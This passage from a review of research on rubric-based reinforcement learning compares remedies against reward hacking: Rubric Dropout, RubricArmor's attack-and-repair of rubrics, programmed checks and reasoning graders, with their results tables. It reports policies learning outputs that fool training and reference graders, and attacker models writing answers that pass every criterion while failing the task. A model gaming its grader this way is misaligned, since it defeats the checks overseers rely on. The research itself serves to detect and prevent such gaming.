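f(1 − f) × Σ wₖ²δₖ²,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and δₖ is how far the answer's mark on it lies above or below the group's average. Suppose one answer owes its lead to a single criterion of weight 10, and another owes an equal lead to five criteria of weight 2. The variance is five times as large for the first answer. An exploit that satisfies one criterion therefore gets a less steady push than a broad improvement.

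Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. It also has a drawback, because an answer that outscores others only by mentioning the ambulance is reinforced as inconsistently as an exploit. They suggest never hiding vital criteria, but haven't tested this.

They trained policies of three sizes, with GPT-4o-mini as the training grader and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference. Each cell gives the gap between the two graders' scores in percentage points, with the reference grader's score in brackets. Both are averages over steps 400 to 600.

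| Subject and policy size | Nothing hidden | 30% hidden | 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 40.3 (28.2) | 38.7 (29.2) | 38.4 (30.1) |
| Medicine, 4B | 46.9 (23.2) | 43.2 (23.9) | 44.4 (26.2) |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 50.0 (16.3) | 50.7 (18.0) | 52.5 (16.3) |
| Science, 8B | 37.2 (50.4) | 29.9 (56.8) | 29.5 (57.4) |
| Science, 4B | 46.6 (41.6) | 40.1 (47.0) | 43.2 (43.7) |
| Science, 1.7B | 48.1 (34.4) | 45.2 (36.8) | 43.9 (37.8) |

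Dropout narrowed the gap in every setting except the smallest medical policy, where the gap widened. It slowed the damage but didn't stop it. In science, the 8B policy's reference score fell 16.4 points from its peak when dropout hid half the criteria, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak of 67.5 would have given a better score than the run with dropout, which averaged 57.4 late in training, but a developer needs the reference grader to know when to stop.

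The medical gains may be partly luck. Nearly every figure comes from one run, but Yang and colleagues trained the 4B medical policy twice with half the criteria hidden. One run scored 26.2 and the other 23.1, no better than the 23.2 with none hidden. The 8B medical policy scored 27.7 with 60% hidden and 28.2 with none hidden, a smaller difference than the gap between those two 4B runs. The 8B science policy's gain of 7 points is harder to explain by chance.

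Random hiding also works poorly when a rubric contains redundant criteria. If two criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, both are hidden only a quarter of the time. Block Dropout hides similar criteria together. In the main comparisons, it raised the reference score by 0.8 to 2.8 points more than ordinary dropout did, but in the other pair of 4B medical runs it scored 1.1 points lower.

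A second group has since tested the method. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) trained a 4B policy with a different grader, and dropout raised late-training scores on all four of their tests by 1.3 to 4.2 points. They also noticed that in chat training, scores on conciseness criteria fell while the total reward rose.

Their own remedy sorts the criteria into a few dimensions, such as factual reliability and communication style. It compares the answers within each dimension and weights the dimensions equally, so fifteen criteria about facts can't outweigh two about style. This method gained 5.1 points on the chat test and 3.6 and 9.0 on the two science tests, more than dropout did. In medicine, where the weights were already more balanced, it gained 1.9 points, about the same as dropout.

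### Repairing the rubric before training

Hiding criteria can't make up for one that the rubric's author forgot. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different team from *Rubric Dropout*, looks for such gaps before training starts. In one of its examples, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and it still gets full marks because the rubric covers only the name.

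Their method, RubricArmor, repeats a cycle of attack and repair:

1. An attacking model writes an answer that should pass every criterion but fail the task, and describes the defect.
2. A grader checks that the answer really gets full marks.
3. A separate judge, which doesn't see the rubric, confirms that the defect is real and serious.
4. A repairing model rewrites the rubric. The software keeps the new version only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model approves the change.

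The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early if three rounds in a row produce no accepted repair. For example, an attack on the ship rubric might meet all three criteria but include the false claim that steel is lighter than water, which would prompt a new criterion about that error.

The team tested the rubrics by checking how often grading with each one gave the better of two answers a higher score. Accuracy was 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question, 74.0% for the best rival method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. It was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answers, perhaps because some of the imagined defects led to criteria that penalise good answers. The repaired rubrics were hardly any longer than the originals, so the gain didn't come from adding more criteria.

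The team then trained three policies with GRPO on 2,000 real user requests, using the same grader and settings for every kind of rubric. The table shows each policy's length-adjusted win rate against a fixed opponent in the AlpacaEval test, as a percentage.

| Policy | Untrained | Directly written rubric | Best rival method | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6 | 18.2 | 22.8 | 24.3 |
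| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9 | 30.2 | 32.4 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0 | 41.7 | 42.2 | 42.4 |

RubricArmor came first in 13 of 15 comparisons across three tests, though its lead was small for the strongest policy. The runs differ only in the text of the rubrics, so they are good evidence that better criteria can produce better policies.

These results are weaker evidence about exploitation. The team didn't compare the training grader with a reference during training, and calls its evidence on reward hacking indirect. The policies did keep their lead after adjustments for length and formatting, which policies often inflate. But the same model serves as attacker, judge and repairer, so a defect it can't detect would stay in the rubric.

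### Replacing opinions with checks

A grader doesn't need to judge what a program can check. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* applies this to individual criteria for questions about images. For example, if a criterion concerns the time on a clock, a language model extracts the time from the answer, and a program compares it with the correct time. The grader scores the remaining criteria 0, 0.5 or 1.

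The model that extracts values doesn't see the correct ones, because it might copy them. Neither it nor the grader sees the image, because they could use it to work out the right answer and credit a response that never gave it.

The researchers tested these precautions on the grader alone, using 1,000 deliberately bad answers. The table shows the percentage of undeserved credit with the full method and with each precaution removed.

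| Type of answer | Full method | Correct values visible | Image visible | No program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis but no final answer | 11.5 | 15.7 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| Irrelevant | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6 | 7.5 | 6.6 | 7.1 |
| Written to fool the grader | 18.0 | 22.4 | 18.7 | 21.2 |

All four versions were about 95% accurate on ordinary answers, so a normal accuracy test would have missed the difference between them. Even the full method often credited answers written to fool it. On those answers, it made more mistakes on criteria that a program checks (21.4%) than on criteria that the grader judges (13.7%). The program's comparison is reliable, but a language model still supplies the value being compared, and it may fill in an answer that the response only hinted at.

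The researchers also trained a policy with 30 billion parameters on three sets of questions. Its average over 15 tests was 73.5 before training. Rewarding only correct final answers raised it to between 76.4 and 77.4, and the new method raised it to between 77.7 and 78.2. Besides programmed checks, the new method includes a detailed rubric, a gate for essential criteria and a rescaling of scores within each group. The researchers didn't train a policy with the same rubric but without the checks, so the gain can't be credited to the checks alone.

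### Letting the grader reason first

A grader that reasons before marking might detect that an answer's claims are empty. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference grader and trained smaller graders to reproduce its marks from 0 to 9. Some graders wrote only a mark, while others first learned to imitate the reference grader's reasoning. The team then trained three policies with GRPO under each kind of grader.

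The table compares four of the graders. Agreement is with the reference grader on a fixed set of answers, where 100 is perfect.

| Training grader | Agreement | Result of policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, mark only | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, mark only, with a rubric for each question | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning without the reference's examples | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the reference | 89.3 | High reference scores |

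Giving the grader a rubric raised its agreement above that of the best reasoning grader but didn't prevent the hacking. Larger mark-only graders only delayed it. Among graders that had learned from the reference, the one that averaged 982 tokens of reasoning produced stronger policies than those that averaged 43 or 200. But reasoning alone wasn't enough, since a grader that reasoned without ever having seen the reference's reasoning also failed.

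The high reference scores were misleading because the policies had learned outputs that fooled the reference grader and, in some cases, GPT-4.1 in a separate test. Liu and colleagues rewrote the reference grader's prompt several times to target these outputs, but the grader still didn't detect them. A rising reference score can't rule out reward hacking, because the policy may have found an exploit that works on both the training grader and the reference grader.

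### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it changes | Did researchers train a policy with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for evidence | Grader prompt | No |
| Criteria against known tricks | Rubric text | Yes, but with no figures on gaming |
| RubricArmor | Rubric text | Yes |
| Rubric Dropout | Reward rule | Yes |
| Equal weight for each dimension | Reward rule | Yes |
| Programmed checks | Grader prompt, reward rule and grader | Yes, but only with all the changes together |
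| Reasoning before marking | Grader | Yes |

Some remedies from earlier sections were also tested by training a policy. Grouped criteria with failure clauses change the rubric text and the reward rule, while evolving prompts change the rubric during training. Mahmoud and colleagues report that stronger graders reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it. Habibullah and colleagues fine-tuned the grader against harsh preambles, but they tested this without training a policy.

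The choice of remedy depends on the fault. Filling gaps in the rubric may not help if the grader accepts empty claims. If the rubric omits something important, requiring quotations will only help confirm what it already covers. The remedies could be combined, for example by using RubricArmor's rubrics with dropout, but neither team trained a policy with both.

They also differ greatly in the effort and compute they need. Dropout takes one extra line of code. RubricArmor needs several rounds of model calls for each rubric, but only once, before training. A reasoning grader needs a lot of compute at every training step, and Liu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to run theirs, as many as they used to train the policy.
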